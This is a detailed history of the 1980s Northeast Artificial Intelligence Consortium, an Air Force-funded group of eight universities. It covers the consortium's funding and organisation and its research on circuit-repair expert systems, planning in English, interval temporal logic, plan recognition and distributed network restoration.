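# The Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium and Air Force AI funding in the 1980s

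## How the Air Force came to fund a university AI consortium

The Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium (NAIC) was a group of eight universities, seven in New York State and one in Massachusetts, that did artificial intelligence research for the United States Air Force from September 1984 to December 1989. Syracuse University led it. The Rome Air Development Center (RADC), an Air Force laboratory at Griffiss Air Force Base in Rome, New York, sponsored it together with the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds the service's basic research. The members worked on circuit repair, speech, aerial photographs, planning and several other subjects. Much of their work, like most AI of the period, relied on facts and rules written by people.

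### What RADC wanted

RADC worked on command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I), the radars, radio links and computers that commanders use to find out what is happening and send orders. It was part of the Electronic Systems Division, which bought this equipment for the Air Force. The division's budget had more than doubled since 1979, to just over $3 billion in fiscal 1985. Sensors were improving faster than people's ability to interpret the data they produced. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985) quotes RADC's commander, Colonel Carl O'Berry, as saying that an officer in a crisis is "up to the eyebrows in bits and bytes of data" within seconds.

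The division had tried for years to write software that would merge reports from different sensors into one picture. It had limited success, partly because a precise radar fix is hard to combine with a sketchy, ambiguous report. Lieutenant General Melvin Chubb, the division's commander, admitted that the first attempts would have taken more work and money than the Air Force could spare. By 1985 the main obstacle had shifted from computing power to programming the reasoning an experienced officer uses to decide that two reports describe the same column of tanks. RADC hoped AI would provide a way to do this.

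O'Berry also wanted to shorten the twenty-four-hour cycle for planning air missions. Before any real planning, staff had to list candidate targets, check which munitions and aircraft were available and work out the refuelling. O'Berry thought a machine could do nearly all of this sifting and cut the cycle "down to minutes". He made this promise as a laboratory commander in a friendly magazine, but RADC had by then shown that people could talk to a computer in near-normal language about the simpler tasks of battle management.

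### Rules, networks, plans and Lisp

An expert system is a program that solves problems in one narrow field by applying rules that its builders collected from specialists. Each rule has an if-part and a then-part, such as "if the power supply is good and the amplifier gives no output, then suspect the amplifier." A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of the case, adds any conclusions it can draw to those facts, and repeats the process. The best-known early examples came from medicine, among them MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections. Bradley Strait, who directed a computing research centre at Syracuse and was the NAIC's first director, wrote in *Equipment Grant for AI Research* (1986) that these programs did nearly as well as human experts within their restricted fields. He also repeated the standard criticism that their rules linked symptoms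 to diseases but contained little about causes.

Knowledge representation is the study of how to write down knowledge so that a program can reason with it. Rules are one way to do this. Others include formulas of logic; frames, which are like forms with slots to fill in (an aircraft has a type, a base, a fuel load); and semantic networks, in which nodes stand for things and labelled links for the relations between them. The choice affects which inferences take little computation and which facts the program can represent.

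An automated planning program works out a course of action from a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, all supplied by the programmer. Each action is listed with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. For example, loading bombs requires an aircraft on the ground and leaves it armed, while a strike requires an armed aircraft over the target. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The search is the hard part. With ten possible actions at each step, an eight-step plan has 100 million candidate sequences, and a day of air operations has far more than eight steps.

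Researchers wrote most of this software in Lisp, a programming language from the late 1950s that handles lists of symbols as easily as other languages handle numbers. Ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran large Lisp programs slowly, so a few firms sold Lisp machines, single-user workstations with hardware designed for the language. The Rome Air Development Center (RADC) used one to run a program that helped intelligence analysts judge foreign space launches, according to its *Technical Objective Document* (1986), the plan in which the laboratory told industry and universities what it meant to buy.

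### Where Air Force AI money went

Contracts from laboratories such as Rome Air Development Center (RADC) were the most direct route. One of them paid the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering contractor, to build KNOBS, which helped plan attacks on enemy air power. By 1986 RADC was working on a successor that would also cover air defence, interdiction, patrols and close support of troops, and be fit for field use. RADC's Knowledge-Based Software Assistant was a much more ambitious project. RADC planned to develop separate programs that would each help with one part of making and maintaining software, then combine them into a single system for the whole process. The laboratory's planners expected the result to "revolutionize the software paradigm".

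RADC was already funding AI research at Syracuse as well. J. Alan Robinson, the logician whose 1965 resolution rule underlies logic programming, had an RADC contract there to design a language called SUPER and a parallel computer to run it. The language was meant to incorporate both Lisp and Prolog, the main logic-programming language. According to Strait, the design was well advanced in early 1986, and the hardware existed mostly as simulations. Strait does not give the contract's value.

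AFOSR gave grants for basic research, and its money also bought equipment. The clearest figure is $274,028 towards a computer for Syracuse.

Much of the AI work in which the Air Force took part was funded by others. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began Strategic Computing, a programme in chips, computer architecture and AI that lasted until 1993 and cost over $1 billion, according to War on the Rocks. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, presents Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, as its visionary and Robert Cooper, the agency's director, as its salesman. Cooper had to sell it to people who did not care about computer science. He understood, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, that a better "technology base" meant little to them and that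 they wanted to know what weapons they would get and when.

DARPA tied the research to military demonstrations. The Air Force's demonstration was the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems aboard a fighter that would monitor the aircraft and the enemy and advise the pilot. The service had its own reasons to want one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Vast Potential of Tactical Technology* reported that the designers of the next fighter hoped to "offload whatever functions we can from the pilot to expert systems", because too much information could cause a pilot to lose a fight. In its December 1986 plan for fiscal 1988 to 1992, RADC also counted on DARPA to pay for work on expert systems that could cope with missing or uncertain data and run on several processors at once.

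These pieces do not add up to a total for Air Force spending on AI, and no total seems to have been published. Even RADC's own share is hard to isolate, because its plan includes AI under command and control, intelligence analysis, equipment testing and missile defence. The planners reported directing about 69 per cent of the fiscal 1987 budget under their management to Project Forecast II, an Air Force effort to identify promising technologies. That percentage does not show how much went to AI, because the project's list included photonics, survivable communications and "smart skins" for aircraft as well as knowledge-based systems.

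It was a good time to seek funding for AI research. Japan had announced in 1981 that it would build a "fifth generation" of computers around AI, and other countries hurried to start their own projects. The Associated Press (1986) described AI as a $250-million-a-year business in the United States and cited a consultants' forecast of $126 billion by 2005, about five hundred times as much. Air Force Magazine (1986) reported that the service was "moving deliberately to exploit the promise of artificial intelligence".

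Officers had some warning about the sales talk before AI funding fell in the years after 1987. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 1985), a handbook for senior military and civilian leaders by an Air Force intelligence colonel, set out to separate what AI could do from the promotion around it. Clifton wrote that practical intelligent systems were still in their infancy after almost thirty years of research. He included the criticism of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI researchers to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, whose progress is quick at first and then slows to a stop in the upper branches.

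### Why a consortium

RADC's particular difficulty was finding AI researchers. Its planners wrote that good AI research was scarce and clustered in Palo Alto (near Stanford), Cambridge (MIT) and Pittsburgh (Carnegie Mellon), none of which is close to RADC in Rome, New York. DARPA had also long concentrated its AI funding in those places, and Strategic Computing must have made their researchers harder to hire. RADC decided to develop a supply of researchers closer to Rome.

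Four of its directorates (command and control, intelligence, reliability, and communications) joined in the plan and named seven uses that the research should serve:

- planning missions
- helping intelligence analysts
- assisting programmers
- maintaining and testing equipment
- interpreting photographs
- managing communications networks
- processing speech

Several of these topics went almost unchanged to individual campuses. Buffalo worked on maintenance, Clarkson on communications networks, Rensselaer on photographs, and the Rochester Institute of Technology on speech.

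Strait gives three purposes for the consortium: to increase basic AI research at the member universities, to apply AI to problems they shared with the Air Force, and to provide more resources for training new AI researchers and practitioners, "particularly at the Rome Air Development Center". In RADC's own plan, the primary objective is good research on C3I problems, and the growth of the universities is an ancillary objective, meant to ensure that RADC would have people to call on later. These different priorities affect how one judges the results, since a consortium could do well on Strait's first purpose, with more professors and more doctorates, and still produce nothing a commander could use.

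### Members and money

*Executive Summary* (Weiss and Brulé, 1990), the first of eighteen volumes of the consortium's final report, lists eight members: Syracuse University, the State University of New York at Buffalo, Clarkson University, Colgate University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Syracuse was the prime contractor, under Air Force contract F30602-85-C-0008.

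Behind that one number stood several budget lines. In the Pentagon's numbering of the time, a research line that began with 61 paid for basic research and one that began with 62 for exploratory development, the stage at which a laboratory finds out whether an idea has a military use. The lines for the NAIC were:

| Budget line | What it was |
|---|---|
| 62702F | RADC's exploratory development |
| 61102F | Basic research, under a task that RADC's plan labels the university AI consortium |
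| 61101F | The Laboratory Director's fund |
| 33126F | Apparently a communications line, which would fit Clarkson's work |

Weiss and Brulé do not give the amount from each source, which would show how much the Air Force was spending on science and how much on prototypes.

Strait put RADC's sponsorship at over $8 million over five years, or about $1.6 million a year. Split equally among the eight members, that would be $200,000 each per year before administrative costs, enough to support a small research group but not to build a department. The actual shares were almost certainly unequal, since Syracuse had four projects to itself by the end and Colgate only ever had one. Strait was writing in February 1986, with most of the five years still to run, so his figure is what RADC had committed, not what it spent. The consortium also later received money from new contracts.

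Strategic Computing spent over $1 billion in ten years, or about $100 million a year, more than sixty times the NAIC's yearly budget. This somewhat overstates DARPA's AI spending, because Strategic Computing also paid for chips and parallel computers. Still, the NAIC was a small investment for RADC, whose parent division spent about $3 billion in 1985 alone, roughly two thousand times the NAIC's yearly share.

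The consortium's membership changed over time. Colgate left when Sergei Nirenburg, its only principal investigator, took a post at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, the city whose pull the consortium had been founded to offset. Weiss and Brulé came to count Boston University as a "de facto" member after Hamid Nawab of its faculty began working with Victor Lesser of the University of Massachusetts on programs that identify sounds. Five other universities in the region had asked about joining by the end of 1987, but none is on the final list of members.

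### From loose contract to managed consortium

For its first two years, the consortium was mostly a set of separate projects under one contract, and the universities did their own work and reported on it. Weiss and Brulé describe this arrangement as loosely structured "contract management". Strait was director, and Robert Cotellessa of Clarkson was manager.

Volker Weiss, also of Syracuse, took over as director in 1986 and set up an executive committee of four researchers from the member universities, who served staggered two-year terms. In 1987 its members were Bruce Croft of Massachusetts, Stuart Shapiro of Buffalo, Susan Conry of Clarkson and Kenneth Bowen of Syracuse. They met seven times that year and advised Weiss on long-range plans. The committee's work led to a full-time managing director position, which James Brulé filled after a national search. He started on 1 June 1987, and an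 administrative secretary joined him in September.

Brulé and Weiss, in *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report 1987*, call the early efforts to build trust and collaboration "often slow and uneven". They describe the new post as an investment beyond the original funding terms. By their account, the new office cleared a backlog of administrative work, handling over 4,000 pages of documents in half a year. It also started a series of technical reports and revived contacts with companies, whose advisory board had been mostly inactive. In future, companies would pay a membership fee, which the consortium would spend on workshops and students.

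The new managers' account calls for some care because it describes their predecessors' years, but the dates support it. The consortium's list of formal meetings begins only in March 1986, eighteen months after work started. Buffalo and Massachusetts began their joint project on plans in August 1987, and by the end four of the nineteen research projects involved more than one university. The collaboration depended heavily on Massachusetts, which was a partner in three of those four.

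### The machines

In addition to the $8 million, AFOSR gave Syracuse $274,028 towards a VAX 11/780, a general-purpose computer that many people could use at once, through a Defense Department programme for university research instruments. The hardware and software on Strait's list total about $384,000, and Syracuse paid the difference. The university also spent $175,000 on preparing the site. The NAIC projects at Syracuse used the machine heavily, as did other projects, including an expert system for rheumatology and a design program for tall buildings.

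A VAX in Syracuse was of little use to the members in Potsdam and Buffalo, so Robert Meyer and Susan Conry at Clarkson won a $250,000 grant from the same instruments programme. They bought sixteen Texas Instruments Explorers, a type of Lisp machine, at an average of about $15,600 each, and the consortium spread them among its members. Brulé later persuaded Texas Instruments to donate twelve more, bringing the total to 28. With the same machine on every campus, one group could run another's programs without rewriting them, and Weiss and Brulé credit the Explorers with making real collaboration possible. The Explorers mattered most to the smaller members, as the University of Massachusetts alone had 72 Lisp machines by the end.

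## An expert system for circuit repair and a program that discussed plans in English

Stuart Shapiro's group at the State University of New York at Buffalo built two consortium projects on the same software, the Semantic Network Processing System (SNePS). One was a program that found faults in electronic circuits. The other, a joint project with the University of Massachusetts, let people teach a program simple plans in English.

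SNePS stores knowledge as a semantic network, with exactly one node for each concept. A complete statement, such as "John walked to the store", has its own node, so a programmer can attach further statements to it, for instance that somebody doubts it. Rules are also nodes, and SNePS applies them with its own inference engine. CASSIE, the group's language software, translated English sentences into the network and back.

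### Why the repair program worked from the circuit's design

The Versatile Maintenance Expert System (VMES) began in 1984 as a plan for an ordinary rule-based expert system that would advise a technician on testing. *VMES* (Shapiro, Srihari and colleagues, 1985) gives three reasons why the group soon dropped that plan: it was hard to get the rules out of technicians, the program could find only faults that somebody had thought to list, and rules written for one circuit were little use for the next. The last reason matters a lot in electronics, because new products appear quickly and sell for only a few years, and nobody has experience repairing a brand-new board.

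The design of a board, on the other hand, exists before anyone builds it. VMES therefore reasoned from a description of the circuit's structure (its parts and wires) and its function (what each part should put out for given inputs). It counted any mismatch between the value it calculated and the value the technician measured as a fault, so nobody had to list the possible faults beforehand. The group had in mind an experienced technician who can repair an unfamiliar device with only the circuit diagram and general knowledge.

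VMES kept a library of component types and described each type at two levels. The upper level described a component as a black box with inputs, outputs and a function, and the lower level described it as a set of smaller parts wired together. The program saved memory by building the lower-level description only for suspect components, but diagnosis of one test board was four times as fast when it built everything in advance. To prepare VMES for a new device, a user had to describe only the component types missing from the library.

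VMES also recorded which chip held each part, because technicians reason about functions but replace physical objects. In the description of the main test board, two of the three multipliers sat on the same chip, so a fault in either meant replacing both. The user chose a maintenance level at the start, and the program stopped when it reached a unit that a technician at that level would replace whole.

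### Three multipliers and two adders

The main test board was a favourite among researchers in the field. It has three inputs, three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). In the run that Shapiro and colleagues printed in 1985, the inputs were 1, 1 and 3:

| Part | Calculation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | first input × second input | 1 |
| M2 | first input × third input | 3 |
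| M3 | second input × third input | 3 |
| A1 (first output) | M1 + M2 | 4 |
| A2 (second output) | M2 + M3 | 6 |

The board put out 2 and 6. VMES traced the wires back from the wrong output and listed A1, M1 and M2 as suspects. It left out M3 and A2, which do not feed that output. It then prompted the user for the two values entering A1, which were 1 and 3. A1 should have added these to get 4 but put out 2, so VMES reported it as faulty. It still checked M1 and M2, which were fine. The run took 398 seconds on a VAX 11/750, a long time for a board with five parts.

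The group later developed ways to check the part most likely to be faulty first and to stop sooner. *The Versatile Maintenance Expert System (VMES)* (Srihari, Shapiro and Upadhyaya, 1990) describes a method that ranks a part higher the more wrong outputs it feeds and lower the more correct outputs it feeds. On this board M2 feeds one of each, so it would come after A1 and M1. Once the program found that A1 was faulty, no errors would be left unexplained, so it would stop after one check instead of three.

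This ranking has an obvious weakness. The same pattern of good and bad outputs always produces the same order, and it is easy to invent a fault that sits near the end of the list. VMES therefore revised the list after every check. Suppose, as an illustration, that the board had put out 5 and 6, and that the values entering A1 were 2 and 3. A1 has added correctly, but the 2 should be a 1. VMES would move M1, the source of the wrong value, to the front of the list and M2 to the back. It would also eliminate any suspect that no longer had a path to an unexplained error. (Weiss and Brulé's summary has the reordering rule backwards, which would send the technician to the healthy side of the circuit first.)

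### How many parts need checking

Srihari and colleagues calculated that a technician using this method would check about log *n* parts on average when one of *n* parts is faulty. Let L(*n*) be the average number of checks with *n* suspects. The technician always makes one check, and with probability 1/*n* it finds the culprit. Otherwise the result rules out some of the other suspects and leaves between 1 and *n* − 1 of them. If each of those numbers is equally likely, then

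L(*n*) = 1 + [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(*n* − 1)] / *n*

This simplifies to L(*n*) = L(*n* − 1) + 1/*n*, and so to

L(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

The sum is close to the natural logarithm of *n*. For 64 parts, it is about 4.7 checks (the logarithm is 4.2). Testing the parts one by one takes about 32. Doubling the circuit to 128 parts adds only about 0.7 of a check.

The calculation makes the common simplifying assumptions that every part is equally likely to fail, that the fault does not come and go, that the technician can measure any point in the circuit, and that no stray connection joins two wires. The result depends most on a further assumption, that every number of remaining suspects is equally likely, which means that an average check removes about half of them. But if 64 parts form a single chain and the program starts at the output end and works backwards, each check clears only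 one part, and the average number of checks goes back up to about 32.

The group also ran a simulation on a 15-part circuit that compares two four-bit numbers. Over 100 trials with one random fault, VMES started with an average of 11.55 suspect parts and needed 1.93 checks. With two faults it needed 3.46, which fits the group's result that *k* faults in a circuit of *n* parts take at most about *k* log *n* checks. The formula gives 3.3 checks for one fault among 15 parts, so VMES did better than predicted, probably because the formula ignores the initial ranking. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small circuit with simulated faults.

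### A real board, and circuits with memory

RADC recommended a more realistic test, a Heathkit printer buffer, which stores data on its way to a printer. The buffer had a microprocessor, memory chips and more than fifty logical components. The group assembled it from a kit and could create faults by removing or damaging real parts.

It is unclear how much of the circuit VMES diagnosed. Weiss and Brulé write that it diagnosed parts of the circuit, but Srihari and colleagues write that at the middle and lowest levels of the design "actual diagnosis has not been carried out". At the top level, VMES had a few troubleshooting rules, such as one that attributed a random display to wrongly installed chips. Weiss and Brulé may have meant these rules, although the project had set out to avoid rules of this kind. On either account, VMES never diagnosed the whole board.

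The group had trouble partly because it lacked the manufacturer's design and simulation details. This is a problem for the 1985 argument for VMES, which was that such details are readily available. A manufacturer has them, but a workshop repairing a purchased device may not. VMES did diagnose three smaller circuits: the comparator, a signal converter and a four-bit multiplier with memory.

The program became much faster over the five years. After the group moved it from a Unix computer to the Texas Instruments Explorers, it ran at least ten times as fast. The group changed the version of SNePS and the dialect of Lisp at the same time, so the speedup did not come from the Explorers alone.

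The group made a smaller gain by changing how SNePS used its rules. To test a wire, SNePS applied a general rule about all wires and saved a specific version for that type of wire. On the next wire of the same type it ran both rules, and the test took 43 seconds, compared with 39 for the first. When the group blocked the general rule wherever a specific one existed, the second test took 27 seconds.

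Circuits with memory caused a deeper problem. The outputs of the multiplier and adder board depend only on its present inputs, but most commercial devices also store values from earlier steps. To simulate such a device, a program must keep a value for each memory element and overwrite it at every tick of the clock. SNePS followed the principles of logic programming and had no variables that a program could overwrite, so the group had to write a new representation of devices directly in Common Lisp, outside SNePS, for a version called VMES II.

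VMES II also used the wrong value itself, whereas the older method used only the fact that it was wrong. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If it puts out 1 when its inputs should be 1 and 0, the input to suspect is the one that should be 0. For a multiplier that gives 49 for 6 × 8, VMES II would use such knowledge to shorten the list of suspects, then ask the user for their values at each tick. The method still assumed that the user could measure all those values, which the group admitted was simplistic.

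### Teaching a program plans in English

The planning project also began with a limitation of SNePS. Its inference engine saved time by deriving each conclusion only once, which is sensible for facts, but a plan may require doing the same thing twice. *Discussing, Using, and Recognizing Plans* (Shapiro and Woolf, 1990) explains that SNePS therefore could not use its reasoning rules as instructions, and Buffalo set out to add a separate component for planning and acting.

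The resulting program, SNACTor, controlled a simulated robot arm in a world of toy blocks on a table. It started with no knowledge of blocks, and a person typed in what it needed. One such sentence was "Before picking up a block the block must be clear." The grammar treated "before" as the sign of a precondition. It turned "a block" into a variable and "the block" into a reference back to that variable. SNACTor then stored the rule and restated it in English, so that the person could check it. Other sentences worked in the same way:

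| Wording | What SNACTor stored |
|---|---|
| "Before picking up a block …" | For every block *x*, *x* must be clear before the arm picks it up |
| "After picking up a block …" | For every block *x*, the arm holds *x* after picking it up |
| "A plan to achieve that a block is held …" | For every block *x*, picking up *x* is a plan for holding *x* |
| "If a block is on a support …" | For every block *x* on a support *y*, a plan for clearing *y* is to pick up *x* and then put it on the table |

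When a person typed a command, SNACTor looked up a plan and put its steps in a queue. Before each step, it checked the preconditions. If one was false, SNACTor put the task of making it true at the front of the queue. The program could also describe a plan without carrying it out, for example how it would pile A on C on B.

The last rule in the table shows why the program needed belief revision, which means keeping track of the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when one of them fails. Suppose block A sits on block B and the program has to clear B. It uses the rule to derive a plan to pick up A and put it on the table, and SNePS stores this plan like any other conclusion. Now suppose A is on the table and block C is on B. The stored plan still matches the goal of clearing B, but moving A would not clear it.

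SNePS avoided this mistake by recording that the plan depended on three assumptions: A is a block, B is a support, and A is on B. When the arm picked up A, the program dropped the assumption that A was on B, which made the plan unavailable. With C on B, the general rule produced a new plan that moved C. If someone put A back on B, the old plan became available again. Buffalo made belief revision a standard part of SNePS in version 2.1, with help from a group at the Technical University of Lisbon.

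SNACTor had no common sense beyond what people typed in. In one demonstration the command was to put block D on B while A was on B. SNACTor picked up D, found that B was not clear, and picked up A as well. The simulated arm could hold only one block, so the picture showed D hanging in the air. A few more English sentences about the hand fixed this without any change to the program, which is a real advantage. The next plan was still clumsy. Asked to put A on B while D was on B, SNACTor picked up A, put it down again, moved D to the table and then went back for A, taking six actions when four would have been enough.

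The same stored plans let the program guess what someone else was doing. Told that John had picked up block B, it listed three possibilities: John was putting B on C, piling A on B on C, or piling B on C on A. It did not rank them. (Henry Kautz at Rochester developed a formal theory of how to narrow down such lists.)

All of this used a fragment of English and a grammar written for the blocks world. Only SNACTor could move anything in that world, and the program assumed that every action would succeed. RADC wanted help with planning air missions, where other agents also act and actions can fail.

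### Massachusetts and the physics lesson

Massachusetts was supposed to test the Buffalo software on harder texts. The partners first considered reports of rocket launches, which had an obvious intelligence use, but could not get realistic examples with the sensitive details removed. Beverly Woolf's group worked mainly on descriptions of tutoring instead.

The new SNePS was not yet working, so the group spent several months on GRAPPLE, a planning program from its own university. GRAPPLE recognised plans by following actions as they happened, but a written story can mention events out of order, and the program could not reorder them. It also failed to discard wrong guesses. Besides, a good tutor rarely follows a fixed plan and usually decides what to do next based on the student's last answer.

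The group then wrote its own program, the Tutoring Observation Module (TOM), on top of SNePS. Its main text was a paragraph in which Nancy asks Tom whether an inanimate object exerts a force. Tom says no. Nancy points to a book on a table, then puts the book on Tom's hand and asks him to compare the two situations. Even "Tom said no" is hard for a program to interpret, because the sentence does not state what he denies. TOM kept track of the topic across sentences and linked the "no" to the statement currently in focus. "The two situations" is harder, since the paragraph doesn't call anything a situation. The group's method was to search for concrete scenes connected with a topic word such as "force."

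Weiss and Brulé write that the Massachusetts system could comprehend and reason about texts on tutoring, physics and international relations, though the details are more modest. The group simplified the paragraph before TOM read it, cutting the phrase "such as a table", changing "Tom had to exert" to "Tom exerted", and replacing Tom's statement that he didn't think so with a plain "no". When TOM answered a question about the story, it inferred the answer but printed a sentence the group had written in advance.

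The collaboration was looser than the shared Explorers might suggest. Massachusetts received SNePS 2.0 early and helped debug it, but midway through the project it stopped adopting Buffalo's revisions and kept its own copy so that it could get on with its research. Belief revision became standard only in version 2.1, so the Massachusetts copy may never have had it.

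## Reasoning about time, recognising plans and sharing control

Planning programs of the early 1980s mostly treated an action as an instant change from one state of the world to the next. Buffalo's block-stacking program worked this way, and it had only one arm to move. An air mission is harder to describe, because tankers, jammers and bombers work at the same time and a strike may be safe only while the jamming lasts. James Allen's group at the University of Rochester looked for ways to represent actions that take time, overlap and sometimes fail. Clarkson University worked on planning for situations where no single program has all the information or controls all the equipment.

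### Thirteen relations between intervals

Allen described time as intervals, each with a start and an end, rather than as clock readings. Planners often know that a strike comes after refuelling long before they know the hour of either. Any two intervals stand in exactly one of thirteen relations: the seven in this table and the reverses of the first six.

| Relation | Meaning | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
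| A before B | A ends, and B starts after a gap | after |
| A meets B | A ends exactly when B starts | met by |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, B starts before A ends, and B ends last | overlapped by |
| A starts B | Both start together, and A ends first | started by |
| A during B | A starts after B does and ends before B does | contains |
| A finishes B | A starts after B does, and both end together | finished by |
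| A equals B | Both start together and end together | equals |

Suppose a refuelling (A) is before a strike (B), and the strike is during a period of radar jamming (C). The refuelling must then end before the jamming does. That eliminates eight relations and leaves five: A may be before C, meet it, overlap it, start it or fall during it. Nothing more precise follows, because the jamming could have begun at any time before the strike.

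A program using Allen's method keeps a list of the relations still possible between each pair of intervals, and a table of the results of all 169 ways to combine two relations. When someone adds a fact, the program looks up what follows for neighbouring intervals, removes the relations that are no longer possible, and does the same for every pair whose list has shrunk. If other facts showed that the refuelling was either during the jamming or after it, only "during" would appear on both lists. An empty list means the facts contradict each other.

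Allen's interval logic is older than the consortium. DAML (2002), a Pentagon programme on web languages, dates it to 1983. The group's work under the consortium included TIMELOGIC, a publicly released version in Common Lisp, and a more careful theory of the intervals.

Allen and Patrick Hayes published the first version of that theory in 1985. They showed that "meets" is enough to define the other twelve relations. For example, A is before B if there is an interval that A meets and that meets B, such as the gap between the refuelling and the strike. They could then state the whole theory in a few axioms about one relation. They also distinguished two things that people call a point in time: a moment, which is an interval too short to divide, and the place where two intervals meet, which has no length. This avoids an old puzzle about whether a lamp is on or off at the instant someone switches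 it on, because the dark interval meets the lit one with no time in between.

Allen's program is fairly fast, since doubling the number of intervals makes it take about eight times as long. But it checks only three intervals at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves more. In 1986, Marc Vilain and Henry Kautz, then a doctoral student at Rochester, proved that finding every consequence is NP-hard, so all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst cases.

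They suggested a simpler language that compares only the end points of intervals, for which complete reasoning is fast. This language cannot express "A is before B or after B", which a planner needs to represent the fact that two aircraft cannot use the same hose at once. TIMELOGIC offered the richer language and quick answers, but it could fail to rule out a relation that was impossible.

Interval relations also describe when things happen but not what causes them. A planner has to work out what an action leaves unchanged, which researchers call the frame problem. Many researchers wanted one general rule for all subjects. According to Weiss and Brulé, the Rochester group rejected this and wrote separate rules for each subject that listed everything that could cause a given change. Suppose the list says that only a bomb or a repair crew can close a runway. If neither has arrived, the planner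 concludes that the runway is still open. That conclusion could be wrong if the list omits a cause, such as a flood.

The group also developed a logic for simultaneous actions that affect each other, and a statistical treatment of actions that sometimes fail. Rochester released HORNE and its extension RHET, two systems that combined logic with frames, so that others could use such formalisms. Its closest approach to a physical test was ARMTRAK, a model railway on which a first version of a problem solver reasoned, sensed and acted in real time.

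### Guessing a plan from a few acts

Kautz's 1987 doctoral thesis gave a formal theory of plan recognition, which means inferring what someone is trying to do from the actions observed so far. Buffalo's program could list the plans that fitted an act. Kautz worked out what an observer may conclude from several acts, and what assumptions those conclusions require.

The theory starts from a hierarchy of plans, which records the steps of each plan and which plans are special cases of others. His best-known example needs only a small one:

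| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hunting | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cashing a cheque | Go to a bank |

On its own, the hierarchy lets an observer infer only steps from plans, for example that someone who robs a bank gets a gun. Kautz then assumed that the hierarchy was complete, so that no plan outside it contained these steps. This lets the observer also infer plans from steps. Someone who gets a gun must be hunting or robbing a bank, and someone who goes to a bank must be robbing it or cashing a cheque.

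Even with these two conclusions, a man seen doing both could be a hunter who needs cash. Kautz's last step was to look for the fewest plans that explain all the observed acts. One plan, robbing a bank, explains both acts, while hunting and cashing a cheque would be two plans, so the observer concludes that the man is robbing the bank.

More evidence can change the conclusion. If the man then goes to the woods, no single plan covers all three acts, but three pairs of plans do: hunting and cashing a cheque, hunting and robbing a bank, or hiking and robbing a bank. The observer can no longer be sure of a robbery.

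A plan in the hierarchy could also include conditions, such as requiring the same person to perform every step or one step to come before another. Kautz used Allen's interval relations to express the timing. These conditions stop a program from merging unrelated acts, such as a visit to a bank in March and the purchase of a gun in June. The search for the smallest explanation can still become very large, and Kautz developed several practical algorithms for it alongside the theory.

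The theory's known weakness is that it counts plans without accounting for how likely they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that on a given day one person in 1,000 goes hunting, one in 20 cashes a cheque and one in 10 million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, about one person in 20,000 does both. That combination is 500 times as likely as a robbery, but the theory selects the robbery because it is one plan instead of two. When two explanations use the same number of plans, the theory cannot choose between them.

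Assuming a complete hierarchy would also have been a problem for RADC. Its intelligence analysts most needed help when an opponent did something new, and a new plan would not be in the hierarchy.

### Restoring circuits without a central planner

In *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill describe their field as the study of how loosely connected problem solvers can together solve problems beyond any one of them. Susan Conry and Robert Meyer at Clarkson chose a military example, the Defense Communications System, which carried the Pentagon's long-distance traffic. Its European part had about 200 sites. Each control centre looked after ten to twenty, and staff at different centres had to cooperate when something broke.

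Clarkson designed programs, or agents, to assist the controllers at each centre. One would assess the network's performance, another would find faults, and a third would restore service. Most of the planning research concerned restoring service. When a link failed, the agents had to find new routes for the broken circuits over spare links or links taken from other traffic.

Ordinary routing programs look for the best route for one circuit at a time. Meyer and Conry (1989), in *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report*, explain that this was unsuitable because the aim was to restore as many circuits as possible, and the best route for one circuit may use up a link that another needs. Clarkson's planner therefore found several routes for each circuit and then chose among them.

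In the first stage, plan generation, each agent had information only about the links that its centre controlled or shared with a neighbour. Meyer and Conry give an example with five centres, A to E, and a broken circuit from a site under E to a site under A. The agent at E found a link to B and asked B's agent to continue the route. B's agent extended it to D. D's agent tried a link back to E, which led nowhere, and another to C. From C, the route could go directly to A or back to B, which could reach A over different links. The agents had found two complete routes, although no single agent had information about every link in either.

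The second route passed through B twice. B's agent had to recognise that its two pieces belonged to the same route, or it might have offered them as alternatives. It also had to avoid sending the circuit in a loop or using the same link twice. Each request therefore carried a list of tags showing which agents had already added pieces. An agent could find its own tags on the list without learning what the other agents had done.

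### Negotiating over a spare link

The second stage, multistage negotiation, dealt with routes that compete for the same links. For example, suppose two circuits have broken. Centre X has to restore circuit 1, and centre Y has to restore circuit 2. Centre Z has one spare link that could carry either. Circuit 1 has no other route, but circuit 2 could take a long detour.

If Y's agent simply took the shortest route, it would use Z's link and leave circuit 1 broken. With negotiation, the exchange would go like this:

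1. The agents at X and Y both propose to use the spare link.
2. Z's agent finds that the link can carry only one circuit. It tells each of the others that its proposal would prevent the other circuit from being restored.
3. Y's agent compares its options. The short route would cost the network circuit 1, and the detour would cost it nothing. It switches to the detour.
4. X's agent keeps the spare link, and both circuits work again.

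Without the detour, the same messages would show that one circuit had to stay broken.

Meyer and Conry describe the mathematics behind these messages. For each piece of a plan, an agent works out a conflict set, the groups of other pieces it might have to give up if it chose that one. From this it derives an exclusion set, which lists the goals it could no longer help to achieve. It then reports the effect to the agents that share links with it. In one example with four goals, if agent D made a particular choice for one goal, it could not help with two of the other three. The network could still achieve all four goals through a different combination of plans, in which D helped with only two. An agent that considered only its own losses could therefore misjudge what the whole network could achieve.

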